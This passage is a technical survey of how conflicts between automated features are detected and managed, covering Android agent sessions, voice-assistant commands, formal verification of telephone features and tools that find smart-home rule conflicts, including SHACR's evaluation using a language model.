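Most apps have no AppFunctions that an agent could call. For these, Android has another framework, Computer Control, in which an agent uses the app's ordinary screens. Only an assistant that the phone's manufacturer has preinstalled can use it. As Android Developers' *Android Computer Control* describes it, a session runs as follows:

1. The assistant requests a session for up to six apps, which it will use one after another.
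2. Android asks the user for permission, unless the user has already given it.
3. Android runs the apps on a virtual display, separate from the one the user is looking at. The assistant takes screenshots, works out what to do next and sends taps, swipes and text.
4. The assistant hands the app to the user when necessary, for example to confirm a payment. The user can also take over at any time.

In a test version of Android 16, 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* found three choices for the screen automation permission: always allow, ask every time (the default) and don't allow. While Gemini works, a notification the user can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen. Google has also designed Gemini to ask for confirmation before a purchase.

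Google also limits which apps Gemini can operate. It started with six in March 2026, including Uber and Starbucks. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists 114 apps for the regular version of Android 17 by November, and 20 more in a test version. Microsoft Word and Outlook were both on the list, but Gemini couldn't yet operate either.

Computer Control requires no changes to apps, and app makers may object to it. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE faced this problem when ZTE gave an assistant called Doubao system-level access without asking app developers. According to Singapore Management University, other platforms' risk controls soon blocked the assistant and forced the companies to withdraw features. Apps could still refuse to work with the agent even though the operating system allowed it to act.

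Android allows one active session at a time. The limit in the source code used to be higher. *Primitive enforcement of session limit*, e Foundation's copy of a 2025 change to Android's code, sets it at five and includes a note to make the number configurable. The change comes with a test that opens five sessions, confirms that Android refuses a sixth, then closes one and checks that a new session can start. Android also closes a session if the assistant crashes, so a crashed assistant can't block other programs from starting one.

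A limit of one is a simple form of conflict management, because it stops two assistants from operating apps on virtual displays at the same time. The first to ask gets the session, regardless of which task is more urgent. According to a code comment that e Foundation also copied, a refused assistant can try again later. But the limit doesn't cover other ways of acting. While Gemini reorders groceries on the virtual display, Perplexity can still change the calendar through its own connection to Samsung's app.

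Android handles conflicts between a user and an agent more directly. *Intercept automated app launches and show a warning* (Komsiyski, 2025), a source code change by a Google engineer, makes Android step in when someone opens an app that an agent is operating. In the text that 9to5Google found, the user can choose "Stop task & open app" and is warned that the agent's progress may be lost. Android thus detects the conflict and lets the user decide. Applying this to two agents would be harder, since neither has an obvious right to decide, and asking the user each time would defeat the purpose of delegating the work.

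The virtual display keeps the agent's taps away from whatever the user is doing, but the agent still uses the same installed app, with its existing data. Suppose Gemini is reordering last week's groceries while the user adds milk to the same account's basket from a laptop. Gemini may check out before the user has finished, or order milk twice because last week's list included it. The session limit doesn't prevent this, because only Gemini is using a virtual display. The warning doesn't either, because the user never opened the app on the phone.

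Apple and Microsoft have built systems that resemble parts of Android's. Apple's App Intents framework, introduced in 2022, lets apps declare actions that Siri and the Shortcuts app can run. In late 2025, Microsoft began testing agent workspaces in Windows 11, where an agent works in a separate session under its own account while the user continues in theirs. The separate account makes it easier to tell the agent's actions from the user's and to restrict the agent's access. However, two agents could still overwrite each other's changes if both had permission to edit the same document.

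### Commands that every agent must honor

Makers of smart speakers faced a version of this problem with voice assistants. In its design guide for products with several voice agents, Amazon asks manufacturers to support *Universal Device Commands*, which a person can give to any compatible agent even if a different agent started the activity. In Amazon's example, one person sets an alarm and leaves the room, then someone else hears it and asks another agent to turn it off. That agent should stop the alarm rather than reply that no alarms are set.

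The recommended commands cover a short list of situations:

- "Stop" ends music, video, a camera feed or an agent's speech, whichever agent started it.
- "Reject" declines an incoming call, whichever agent provides the calling service.
- Volume commands change the volume of the whole device, whichever agent set it last.

If a timer is sounding over music and the user says "stop", the device should end whichever activity is in the foreground. To do this, it needs a shared record of what all the agents are doing and which activity comes first. Physical buttons require something similar, because Amazon recommends one set of playback controls for all agents and the device has to send each press to the right agent. In both cases, a shared component does part of the job of a *feature manager*, which telephone researchers developed to choose between features during a call.

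Unlike Android's access flags, these commands determine what happens when several permitted agents are active. The user's latest command overrides whatever any agent was doing. This rule works well for volume and alarms because the user is present, notices a mistake at once and can easily reverse it. Phones could adopt it for some settings, so that a user could tell any agent to silence the phone and expect the others to comply.

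Calendars and files are harder to control. At 14:30 on the double-booked day, both agents are following earlier instructions and the user may not be looking at the phone. By the time the user notices, both agents may have finished, leaving two entries in the calendar and a courier on the way. A universal "undo" would be more useful than "stop", but the device would have to track which changes belonged together and whether another agent had already relied on them.

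## Checking telephone features with formal models

Android's permission checks and Amazon's universal commands take effect only while programs are running. Telephone researchers also looked for conflicts at the design stage, using *formal methods*. They described features in a mathematical notation and had software search the descriptions for contradictions. By Calder and colleagues' rough count, formal methods had twice as many publications as software engineering approaches to the problem, and four times as many as on-line techniques.

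### Three ways to describe a feature

Calder and colleagues divide the formal methods into three families according to what the engineer writes down.

| Family | Input | What counts as an interaction | Approaches listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties only | statements in a logic about each feature and the basic service | the statements are inconsistent | 7 |
| Behavior only | state machines or similar step-by-step descriptions | deadlock, endless loops, nondeterminism, unreachable states | 14 |
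| Properties and behavior | both | a property that one feature had alone fails in the combination | 10 |

A property specifies what a feature must achieve and leaves open how. For call forwarding on busy, one property is that a call to the busy line eventually goes to the other number. A state machine lists states, such as idle, ringing and talking, and the events that lead from one to another. It contains no statement of purpose, so a tool that has only state machines looks for general signs of trouble:

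- *Deadlock*: each feature waits for the other, and nothing further can happen.
- *Endless loops*: the features keep acting without finishing, as the two copies of Call ASAP do.
- *Nondeterminism*: the same event in the same state can lead to different results, as when call waiting and call forwarding both respond to a second call.
- *Unreachable states*: part of one feature can never run because another feature is present.

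These signs are the same for every feature, so Calder and colleagues think the behavior-only family may be better at finding interactions that nobody predicted. But it can miss a failure that leaves the system running normally. In the earlier screening case, B's forwarding connects A to C, who is on A's blocked list, without causing a deadlock or loop. The tool can detect this failure only if someone has specified that A never reaches C.

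### The central test

Methods that use both kinds of description share one test:

If F₁ ⊨ φ₁ and F₂ ⊨ φ₂, does F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂?

- F₁ and F₂ are behavioral descriptions of two features, each running with the basic service.
- φ₁ and φ₂ (the Greek letter phi) are the properties that the two features should have.
- ⊨ means "satisfies": the property on the right holds in every possible run of the system on the left.
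- ⊕ joins the two features into one system, like the plus sign in Zave's sum of base and features.
- ∧ means "and".

If the answer is no, the features interact. In the screening case, let φ₁ be "A never reaches C" and φ₂ be "every call to B's busy line rings at C". Each feature satisfies its own property when it runs alone. When both run and A calls B's busy line, the network either lets the redirected call through, which violates φ₁, or blocks it, which violates φ₂. Choosing a different ⊕ changes which property fails, but no choice satisfies both.

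Miller and Calder, in *A generic approach for the automatic verification of featured, parameterised systems*, use a narrower version of the test, which checks whether a system with F₁ that satisfies φ still satisfies it after F₂ is added. This shows which feature is disrupted. Neither version separates harmful interactions from wanted ones. In Zave's example of two busy treatments, B1's property fails when B2 takes priority, so the test reports an interaction that the designer intended.

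### Temporal logic and the search through states

A telephone system should run indefinitely, so its properties concern endless sequences of states. *Linear temporal logic*, which Felty and Namjoshi (2000) used in *Feature Specification and Automatic Conflict Detection*, adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" and "not":

- *next p*: p holds in the next state.
- *p until q*: q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that.
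- *eventually q*: q holds now or in some later state.
- *always p*: p holds now and in every later state.

The formula p → q means "if p, then q". It is true whenever p is false, which can hide a conflict.

A *model checker* is a program that takes a model with a finite number of states and works out whether a property holds in all its runs. In the standard form that Miller and Calder define, the model consists of a set of states, one or more starting states, the possible transitions between states, and a label on each state that lists the basic statements true there. The search runs roughly as follows:

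1. The checker begins at a starting state and finds every state that one transition can lead to.
2. It records each state it has visited and continues from the new ones until none are left.
3. For an "always" property, it examines each state. If the property fails in one, the checker returns the path that led there.
4. For an "eventually" property, it looks for a cycle that the system could repeat forever without the required event happening.

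A test run follows one path. A completed search covers every path, so a clean result is a proof, although only about the model.

### Case 1 as two formulas

The conflict over Do Not Disturb needs three basic statements: *event* (a calendar event is on), *courier* (a courier is due) and *dnd* (Do Not Disturb is on). The focus automation should satisfy φ₁ and the delivery assistant φ₂:

φ₁ = always (event → dnd)

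φ₂ = always (courier → not dnd)

| Event on | Courier due | φ₁ requires | φ₂ requires | Settings that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | nothing | nothing | on or off |
| yes | no | on | nothing | on |
| no | yes | nothing | off | off |
| yes | yes | on | off | none |

Only the last row is contradictory. A model checker that searched the combined system would return, for example, a path in which the event begins at 14:00, the automation turns Do Not Disturb on, the courier becomes due at 14:20, and φ₂ fails. If the assistant then turns the setting off, φ₁ fails instead. Ranking the meeting above the courier, or the reverse, would resolve the conflict, which is a separate task from detecting it.

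φ₁ and φ₂ are consistent as whole formulas, since both are true all day if no courier comes during an event. A tool that looked only for inconsistent formulas would therefore report no conflict. Felty and Namjoshi avoid missing the conflict by considering only runs in which both features have something to do at the same time, infinitely often. In the example, every such run reaches the last row of the table.

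Comparing properties would not detect the double booking in Case 2, because the two agents' goals are compatible. A behavioral model can reveal the race, but only if it treats reading the calendar and writing to it as separate steps. If the modeler combines them into one step, "find a free time and book it", the search never reaches the double-booked state.

### The cost of checking every combination

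Twenty features form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2) and 1,140 triples (20 × 19 × 18 / 6). Each check also gets larger as features are added, because the number of possible joint states is the product of the number of states in each feature. Two features with ten states each have up to 100 joint states, three have up to 1,000, and twenty have up to 10²⁰. A checker that examined a million states per second would need about three million years to examine 10²⁰ states. Many joint states are unreachable in practice, but the growth remains a serious obstacle. Calder and colleagues found that only a few approaches in the third family could search all states, while many others examined selected runs.

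In *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties*, Calder and Miller (2006) described a basic call service and its features in Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN, and checked the features in pairs. The number of states grew quickly, and so did the number of cases for each property, since it matters which subscriber has which feature and who calls whom. To handle this growth, they reduced the models, ran the checks with scripts, and used symmetry to apply a result for one subscriber to others with the same features. They describe their analysis as more extensive than others in the field.

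*Filtering* removes combinations that are unlikely to interact, so fewer need the slower checks. Suppose that five of the twenty programs on a phone use Do Not Disturb, six others use the calendar, and the remaining nine each use only their own data. If only programs in the same group can conflict, 10 + 15 = 25 pairs and 10 + 20 = 30 triples remain. But a program like the focus automation, which reads the calendar and changes Do Not Disturb, belongs to both groups and adds pairs. This filter would also discard the earlier pair of smart-home rules in which one switched off the plug that powered the other's camera, because neither rule contains information about that connection.

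A stricter filter looks for a condition that every interaction must meet. *Formal criteria for feature interactions in telecommunications systems* describes a mechanical check of this kind, which flags all potentially critical spots, including some harmless ones, for people to analyze by hand. Such a filter should not discard a real interaction, at least as the paper defines one, but it leaves more manual work. In *Morse*, Millet, Day and Joyce (2018) instead use subject-matter experts' knowledge to reduce the number of combinations in complex systems, such as cars with electronics from several suppliers.

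Most analyses stop at pairs, and Calder (1998) lists this among the weaknesses of the field in *What use are formal design and analysis methods to telecommunications services?* To see what a pairwise check can miss, suppose the delivery assistant becomes more flexible. It now accepts Do Not Disturb being on, provided that the phone makes an exception for the courier's number. The user also installs a strict-silence app that forbids all exceptions. During a meeting with a courier due, each pair of programs can still agree:

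| Programs present | Do Not Disturb | Exception for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Focus automation and delivery assistant | on | yes |
| Focus automation and strict-silence app | on | no |
| Delivery assistant and strict-silence app | off | no |
| All three | no setting works | no setting works |

All three pairs pass, so an engineer who checked only pairs would approve the whole set. The Second Feature Interaction Contest compared automated detection tools in 2000, and its organizers encouraged participants to look for interactions among three features as well as two.

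### A study of ten telephone features

Felty and Namjoshi built a properties-only tool called FIX (Feature Interaction eXtractor) and applied it to ten features from the standards of Telcordia (formerly Bellcore). Each feature has a file of properties, and each property has a triggering condition, an outcome that must follow and, where necessary, an event after which the outcome is no longer required.

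One property of call forwarding on busy shows how much the ordinary description leaves out. Six conditions must hold before the duty to forward arises:

- The subscriber has the feature.
- The subscriber's line is not idle.
- No earlier forwarded call to the same number is still in progress.
- Both numbers are on the same switch.
- The network has forwarded the incoming call at most five times already.
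- The call is still waiting for an answer or some other outcome.

The switch must then forward the call, unless the caller hangs up first.

Defining a conflict took four attempts. Felty and Namjoshi explain them with two simple features. The first must eventually connect every call from *a* to *b*, and the second must eventually forward every such call to *c*. In both cases, the duty ends if *a* hangs up. The features plainly conflict, but a definition has to exclude several ways of satisfying both on a technicality:

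1. Two features conflict if no run satisfies both. This fails to catch the example, because both formulas are true in a run in which *a* never calls *b*.
2. The definition now counts only runs in which both features apply together infinitely often. The example still escapes, because the system could connect each call and then forward it.
3. The next version adds *system axioms*, statements that hold in any reasonable telephone system. One is that the system can't both connect and forward the same call. But *a* might hang up every time before either happens.
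4. The final version leaves out runs in which the caller hangs up while a feature still has a duty to perform. The tool now reports the conflict.

FIX uses an existing model checker, COSPAN, to do the check. Normally a model checker checks whether every run of a program has a certain property. In FIX, the axioms and the extra conditions take the place of the program, and the property is that at least one of the two features fails. If this is true of every run, the features conflict, and a second check produces a scenario in which one works and the other doesn't. Otherwise COSPAN returns a run in which both features work. Reading that run often reveals a missing axiom.

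The ten features had 45 properties between them, and the database contained about 45 axioms. The tool compared every property of each feature with every property of the other nine.

| Feature | Properties | Other features it conflicts with | Conflicting pairs of properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous call rejection (turns away callers who hide their number) | 6 | 8 | 38 |
| Call forwarding, busy line | 3 | 6 | 19 |
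| Call forwarding, no answer | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Call forwarding, make busy (a key makes the line busy so that calls go elsewhere) | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| Call forwarding, variable (sends all calls to a chosen number) | 7 | 8 | 18 |
| Call waiting | 16 | 5 | 17 |
| Denied originating service (no outgoing calls) | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Denied terminating service (no incoming calls) | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Call pickup (answers a call to a colleague's phone) | 2 | 6 | 12 |
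| Distinctive alerting (a special ring for chosen callers) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each conflict appears in two rows, one for each feature. Of the 45 pairs of features, 27 had at least one conflict, with 75 conflicting pairs of properties in total. Some of these have the same cause, so the number of distinct problems is smaller. Distinctive alerting had no conflicts, probably because it changes only how the phone rings, while most of the other features determine where a call goes or whether it goes through.

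A typical conflict is between anonymous call rejection and call forwarding on busy. Suppose a subscriber with both features is on the phone when someone with a hidden number calls. The first feature requires the switch to play the caller a refusal, and the second requires it to forward the call. FIX detected the conflict only because the axioms ruled out doing both at once. Felty and Namjoshi recommend giving rejection precedence.

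Comparing these two features took 18 checks and 20 minutes on a computer of the time. Comparing all ten requires 821 checks, which would take about 15 hours at that speed. That is practical at the design stage, but each new feature has to be checked against every existing one.

The tool found most of the interactions listed in the Telcordia standards and some that the standards did not mention, though Felty and Namjoshi give no figure for either. If the properties and axioms are right, a reported conflict is conclusive, but the tool can miss conflicts when the axioms are too weak or the configuration includes too few subscribers for the problem to appear. By default, the tool assumed that the same person subscribed to both features. An option allowed other arrangements, which matter for cases like the one in which A's screening interacts with B's forwarding. The study didn't check combinations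 of three features.

### Difficulties and replies

Adding a feature usually changes the basic service, which ordinary logic handles poorly because new statements never cancel old conclusions. For example, a person who calls a busy line hears a busy signal in the basic service, but not with call waiting. If the description of the basic service stays the same, the tool reports that call waiting contradicts the telephone system. According to Calder and colleagues, Velthuijsen was the first to describe this problem clearly and suggested logics in which later statements can override earlier ones. Most researchers kept ordinary logic and added special techniques.

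Hall's technique separates what a feature is meant to change, its foreground, from the ordinary behavior it assumes, its background. Many reported interactions are between one feature's foreground and another's background, and Hall's method can rule these out as spurious. Felty and Namjoshi reduced spurious reports differently, by using axioms that cover only what any reasonable system must do and a built-in "disable" statement that lets an engineer switch off one feature in situations where another should apply.

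A proof about a model may also be of little use if the real system behaves differently. Calder warns of a large gap between what specifications prescribe and what services do, and notes that much existing code is undocumented. Suppliers may also keep their specifications private. One response is to derive the model by observing the running system. Calder also proposes using models as prototypes for experiments, and modeling only the critical or poorly understood parts.

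Even an accurate model covers a fixed number of subscribers. A result for three subscribers doesn't automatically hold for four, and no general procedure can settle the question for every number. For some features, Miller and Calder get around this limit by modeling a few subscribers in full and replacing all the others with one abstract component that can do anything the others might do. If a property holds in this small model, it holds for any number of subscribers, provided the replaced subscribers have only "safe" features.

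A feature is "safe" if the method applies to it, but a safe feature can still cause interactions. Call forwarding on busy is safe, but "return when free" is not, because either the subscriber's own copy of the feature or the other person's can trigger it. In *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email*, the same researchers applied this general approach to an e-mail system and obtained results for any number of users.

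Choosing the level of detail is harder than it may seem. According to Calder and colleagues, a description with too little detail leaves open what a feature does not change, while one that is too close to an implementation can produce false alarms. Case 1 illustrates both. Read literally, φ₁ fails even when the focus automation is alone on the phone, because a moment passes between the start of the event and the change of setting. An engineer might correct this by weakening both formulas with "eventually":

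- always (event → eventually dnd)
- always (courier → eventually not dnd)

The false alarm disappears, but the check also misses the real conflict, because a phone that kept switching Do Not Disturb on and off throughout the meeting would satisfy both formulas. It would be better to keep the original formulas and treat the start of the event and the change of setting as a single step. Felty and Namjoshi began with simple statements and added detail where a check required it. For instance, "x hears a busy signal" can become "x hears a busy signal after calling y", but the extra detail makes the checks slower.

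Finally, a tool can't check a property that nobody has written down. The generic signs in the behavior-only family help somewhat, since an engineer can search for deadlocks without knowing what the features are for. Writing the descriptions also helps. Calder and colleagues report that many researchers discovered ambiguities in their features just by making every assumption explicit. But engineers would probably still leave some expectations out. Someone specifying the delivery assistant might require that the courier's call ring but not think to require that the phone return to silence afterward.

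### Evidence from industry

In 1998, Calder saw little evidence that formal methods had uncovered unknown interactions. Calder and colleagues were only slightly more positive in a review a few years later. Most published results were still proofs of concept, and most studies consisted of a small number of experiments on known interactions. The main exception was work by Holzmann and Smith, who used SPIN to verify parts of the PathStar access server, a commercial product from Lucent.

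Two contests provided some evidence that tools could find new problems. In the first, six entrants analyzed ten features and then had about two weeks to add two more, according to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000). Twelve features form 66 pairs. Calder and colleagues report that the competing approaches found unexpected interactions in both contests. The new conflicts that FIX found in the Telcordia standards are further evidence. These collections of features were still small compared with the hundreds in a commercial switch.

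Telephone companies' private practices are harder to judge. Calder and colleagues note that the industry encouraged formal methods more than most others, but that competition made companies reluctant to discuss what they did. They assume that companies adopted some of the techniques. Filtering had the clearest support, including at least one industrial-scale study. Many researchers had come to accept that automated tools were suitable only for directing a thorough analysis by people.

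## Finding conflicts among home automation rules

Telephone features were hard to check largely because they were hard to describe accurately. Home automation rules are easier to describe. A typical rule fits in one sentence, such as "When the front door opens (the trigger), if it is after sunset (the condition), turn on the hall light (the action)." That sentence describes everything the rule can do, and the rule normally does the same thing each time.

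Many homes also run small apps that outside developers write for platforms such as Samsung's SmartThings. Most of these apps reduce to rules too. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) describes HomeGuard, a tool that follows every path through an app's code and lists the rules it finds. At the first attempt, HomeGuard extracted the right rules from 124 of 146 SmartThings apps. Taking rules from the code itself avoids much of the gap between specification and behavior that Calder saw in telephony.

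### Three kinds of conflict

Chi and colleagues write a rule as a trigger T, a condition C and an action A. Two rules give opposite commands to one appliance when

T₁ = T₂, C₁ ∩ C₂ ≠ ∅ and A₁ = ¬A₂

Two rules can conflict when they have the same trigger, their conditions can hold at the same time, and their actions are opposites. In the paper's example, both rules start when someone turns on the television. One opens the window if the temperature is above 30 °C, and the other closes it if it is raining. On a hot, rainy day, both apply. When the researchers ran the two rules together repeatedly, the window's switch sometimes went on, sometimes went off, and sometimes did both, in either order. This is a goal conflict like the one over the delivery during a meeting, although the researchers call it a race, because timing only determines which rule wins.

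In the second kind, one rule's action triggers another rule through a physical change. Marghalani and colleagues, whose SHACR study also included the camera and plug example, describe a heater and a motorized window. If one rule starts the heater when the room is below 20 °C and another opens the window when it is above 24 °C, the heater warms the room until the window opens, cold air comes in, and the heater starts again. Neither rule mentions the other's device, and only the air in the room connects them, so the loop also depends on the weather and on whether the heater and the window's temperature sensor are in the same room.

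The third case, also from the SHACR study, takes three rules:

1. A schedule starts the robot vacuum while the residents are out.
2. The vacuum crosses the entrance hall and sets off the motion sensor there.
3. A second rule treats movement in the entrance as a sign that somebody is home, and sets a "presence" flag.
4. A third rule unlocks the front door in the daytime whenever that flag is set.

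The apartment is now empty and unlocked. If any one of the three rules had been missing, the door would have stayed locked, so checking the rules in pairs could miss the problem. Checking all three together could also miss it, because step 2 isn't in any of the rules. Somebody has to supply that fact about vacuums and motion sensors.

A safety rule may not help. *IOTSAFE* (Ding, Hu and Cheng, 2021) describes a similar case in a home with a policy against opening windows when nobody is there. A robot vacuum sets off a motion sensor, and an app responds by switching the home to "stay" mode, so the policy no longer applies.

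### From telephone services to appliances

The telephone researchers themselves brought the subject into the home. Kolberg and Magill, who had checked the TINA telephone architecture for interactions, joined Wilson in 2003 to adapt a telephone classification to household appliances. Kolberg, Magill and Wilson, in *Compatibility Issues between Services supporting Networked Appliances*, give four types:

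| Type | What happens | Household case |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple action | two services control one appliance | the burglar alarm needs the video recorder while it is recording a show |
| Shared trigger | one event starts conflicting actions | a warm room starts the air conditioning and opens the windows |
| Sequential action | one service's action triggers another | the climate service lowers the blinds, and the movement sets off the burglar alarm |
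| Missed trigger | one service's action keeps another from starting | the security service lowers the blinds, so the room never gets warm enough for air conditioning |

They couldn't find a harmful example of the last type and left it out of their further work. Chi and colleagues later built such an example. Their NightCare app turns off a floor lamp when the home is in sleep mode, and their BurglarFinder app relies on that lamp's state to detect a break-in. With both installed, the burglar detection stops working without warning.

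Kolberg and colleagues point to two ways home automation differs from telephony. Nothing in a home corresponds to the end of a call, and appliances can affect one another without exchanging a message, so a tool that watches only the network will miss some interactions. *Modeling and Detecting Feature Interactions among Integrated Services of Home Network Systems* (Igaki and Nakamura, 2010) includes the second difference in a formal model that separates conflicts on one appliance from conflicts through the environment. Igaki and Nakamura applied the model to seven services, with one method for use before deployment and another for use during operation.

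Wilson, Kolberg and Magill, in *Considering Side Effects in Service Interactions in Home Automation*, considered checking for conflicts in advance unworkable because devices come and go and services change their behavior accordingly. They proposed a run-time manager that makes a device reserve a variable, such as temperature, before it acts. The manager handled ten of eleven test scenarios correctly. It failed on a loop between a heater and an air conditioner because each device had released the temperature before the other tried to reserve it. This is a weakness of judging one action at a time, and a search through sequences of states is better suited to finding such loops.

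### Checking real apps

By 2018, enough SmartThings apps had been published to test the formal approach on programs that people used. Celik, McDaniel and Tan (2018) built Soteria, a tool that derives a state model from each app's code. For example, an app with a water sensor and a valve has four states, since the sensor is wet or dry and the valve is open or closed. Soteria then merges the models of apps that share devices and passes the result to a model checker.

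For example, one app opens a water valve to feed the sprinklers when there is a fire, and another closes the main valve when it detects a leak. In a fire, the leak detector senses water from the sprinklers, so the second app closes the main valve and cuts off their supply.

Celik and colleagues checked 65 apps against 35 properties. Nine apps violated a property on their own. Of 28 groups of apps that a user might install together, three had conflicts, which violated 11 properties. The researchers confirmed every reported violation by hand. They also asked on a SmartThings forum whether the behavior of the flagged single apps was unwanted, and some of the eight people who replied had uses for it. One app sounded an alarm when a flood sensor was dry, which a user found handy as a reminder to water the trees at Christmas. Another switched lights on and off in an empty house, which could make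 it look occupied. As with Zave's busy treatments, only the owner could decide whether the violations were faults.

In *IotSan*, Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2018) translated apps into the Promela language and checked them with the SPIN model checker, both of which Calder and Miller had used for telephone calls. They checked 150 apps in 76 configurations against 45 properties and found 147 violations. They attribute 135 to the apps and their interactions, and 12 to failed devices or lost messages. In one case, it took four apps to unlock the main door at night. The lights went off, which changed the home's mode, and an app responded to the new mode by unlocking the door.

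Many of the problems came from how people set up the apps. Seven student volunteers configured a thermostat app meant to control either a heater or an air conditioner, and five of them connected both. The volunteers' configurations accounted for 97 of the 135 violations. A tool that checked only the apps' code could not have found these violations.

State explosion was a problem here too, as it was in telephony. For five related apps and ten devices, the check took about seven seconds with six events and more than 23 hours with eleven. Even these times relied on a shortcut, in which the tool follows each outside event to its last consequence before considering the next. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed all possible overlaps in a smaller system, a check with four events had not finished after a week. The shortcut missed nothing in the few small systems where they compared the two methods,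 but by design it excludes the kind of overlap that caused the double-booked calendar.

HomeGuard compares two rules at a time instead of searching sequences of states. It uses a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, to check whether any temperature, time or device setting would make the rules interfere. This takes at most 1.2 seconds per pair on a 2017 phone, so the check can run each time the owner installs an app or changes its settings. Among 90 published apps, Chi and colleagues found two that together could unlock a door after its owner had left. One locks the door automatically when the owner leaves, and the other reverses the state of the lock when the owner taps a button. An owner who leaves and then taps the button to lock the door will unlock it instead.

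### Predicted effects and real rooms

Checks that include physical effects can raise many false alarms. A tool programmed only with the fact that heaters affect temperature will connect every heater to every temperature sensor, even though a heater in one room is unlikely to affect a sensor in another. Ding and colleagues measured this in a three-room home. Their analysis of the apps predicted 130 possible physical interactions, but when they operated the devices and watched which sensors responded, only 39 (30%) were real.

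Timing also matters. In their tests, after a rule switched the heater off at 82 °F, an infant's room could still warm to 85 °F (29 °C) and stay there for about half an hour. A model in which "heater off" means "no more heating" would classify that rule as safe. Cheap battery-powered sensors make such effects harder to detect because some report only every ten minutes to an hour.

Tools can also miss physical conflicts. Ozmen and Celik (2021), in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, combined analysis of app code with measurements of how devices affect their surroundings, and found 16 policy violations. Earlier methods found only two of these, and 18 of their 20 warnings were false alarms. Both studies suggest that the tools' errors came from limited knowledge of the home rather than from their logic.

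### SHACR: physical effects in a graph

Marghalani and colleagues address this by storing the physical facts together with the rules. SHACR keeps a *knowledge graph*, a network of labeled points (nodes) and connections (edges), which are also labeled. Some nodes represent places, such as an apartment and its rooms. Others represent devices, what each device can do, and what it can report, such as whether a lock is engaged. Each room also has nodes for conditions such as temperature and smoke. Every rule has separate nodes for its trigger, condition and action, with edges linking them to whatever they refer to.

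The most important edge, AFFECTS, leads from something a device can do to a state or room condition that changes as a result. One such edge connects the plug's power to the camera's, and another connects running the vacuum to "motion detected". The system creates these edges from device documentation and the text of the rules when it loads a home.

Each kind of conflict then corresponds to a pattern in the graph:

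- *Logical*: the actions of two rules lead to the same device state and give it different values. This pattern needs no AFFECTS edge.
- *Semantic*: one rule's action leads through an AFFECTS edge to a room condition, and that condition appears in the trigger or condition of another rule. The heater and the window form this pattern.
- *Physical*: a longer path through several kinds of node connects two rules, and the combined effect breaks a safety requirement, such as keeping the door locked when nobody is home.

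In the vacuum example, the path runs from the vacuum rule to "motion detected", then through the presence rule and its flag to the rule that unlocks the door. The formal definition of logical conflicts omits the requirement that both rules can apply at the same time, although the accompanying text includes it. The formal definition of physical conflicts doesn't list rules among the permitted intermediate nodes, although the vacuum's path goes through the presence rule.

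A program could search the graph for these patterns directly. An earlier version of SHACR did this for pairs of rules, but it could detect only logical conflicts. The final version retrieves the part of the graph that covers one apartment and has a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, decide which rules conflict. The paper calls detection "deterministic", but that word describes the stored graph better than the language model's decision. Unlike a completed model-checking search, a clean result from the language model does not prove that there are no conflicts.

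After finding a conflict, SHACR explains it and proposes a repair from a short list of permitted changes, such as an extra condition that keeps two rules from running together. The owner must approve the change before the system applies it. A final step checks whether the two rules still give contradictory commands to a shared device. This test suits logical conflicts but not the case of the vacuum and the door. The published evaluation covers detection but not the quality of the repairs.

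### The test on 203 rules

The test used 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments. Marghalani and colleagues took the rules from public SmartThings and Home Assistant collections and adapted them where necessary. They labeled 88 rules as involved in a conflict and the other 115 as free of conflicts.

They scored each run by its F1, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged rules that really are in conflict, and *recall* is the share of conflicting rules that the system flags. If P is precision and R is recall, then

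F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect result and falls sharply if either precision or recall is low. With the graph and no examples in the prompt, SHACR flagged 90 rules, 70 of them correctly, and it should have flagged 88. Precision was therefore 70/90, or 0.78, recall was 70/88, or 0.80, and F1 was 0.79.

| What Claude Sonnet 4 received | Conflicting rules found (of 88) | Clean rules flagged (of 115) | F1 |
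|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rules only | 42 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Graph | 70 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Graph and three examples of conflicts | 79 | 20 | 0.84 |
| Graph, three examples of conflicts and four of clean rules | 79 | 0 | 0.95 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they use the same model and differ only in the graph. With the graph, total errors fell from 60 to 38. Worked examples helped much less without the graph. The text-only score rose to 0.72 with three examples but dropped back to 0.66 with all seven. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also working from text alone, scored between 0.67 and 0.70.

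Both models date from 2025, and a stronger model might need less help. It could probably infer that a vacuum sets off motion sensors, since this is general knowledge. But no model could determine from the rules which plug powers the camera in a particular living room.

The researchers also rebuilt two older detectors, IoTC² and VISCR, from their published descriptions. These compare rules without a graph or a language model, and they scored 0.54 and 0.49. They look only for contradictory commands, so they missed all 50 rules whose conflicts were semantic or physical. Without examples, SHACR found 89% of the logical conflicts and 77% of the physical ones, but only 52% of the semantic ones, for which the model has to judge whether a side effect such as a warmer room is unwanted.

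### How far the scores generalize

The score of 0.95 is probably too optimistic, because Marghalani and colleagues chose the four clean examples to match the false alarms from their earlier runs and then tested the system on the same 203 rules. They acknowledge that the perfect precision may not carry over to real homes. A fairer test would use the seven examples on apartments that weren't used to choose them.

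The apartments were also small, with fewer than three rules each on average, and 43% of all rules were in conflict. The rate may be much lower in real homes, though the paper calls this distribution sparse. A lower rate would make false alarms a bigger problem. If only 50 of 1,000 rules were in conflict, then at the rates SHACR achieved without examples, it would flag about 40 of those 50 and about 165 of the 950 clean rules, so only about one warning in five would be correct.

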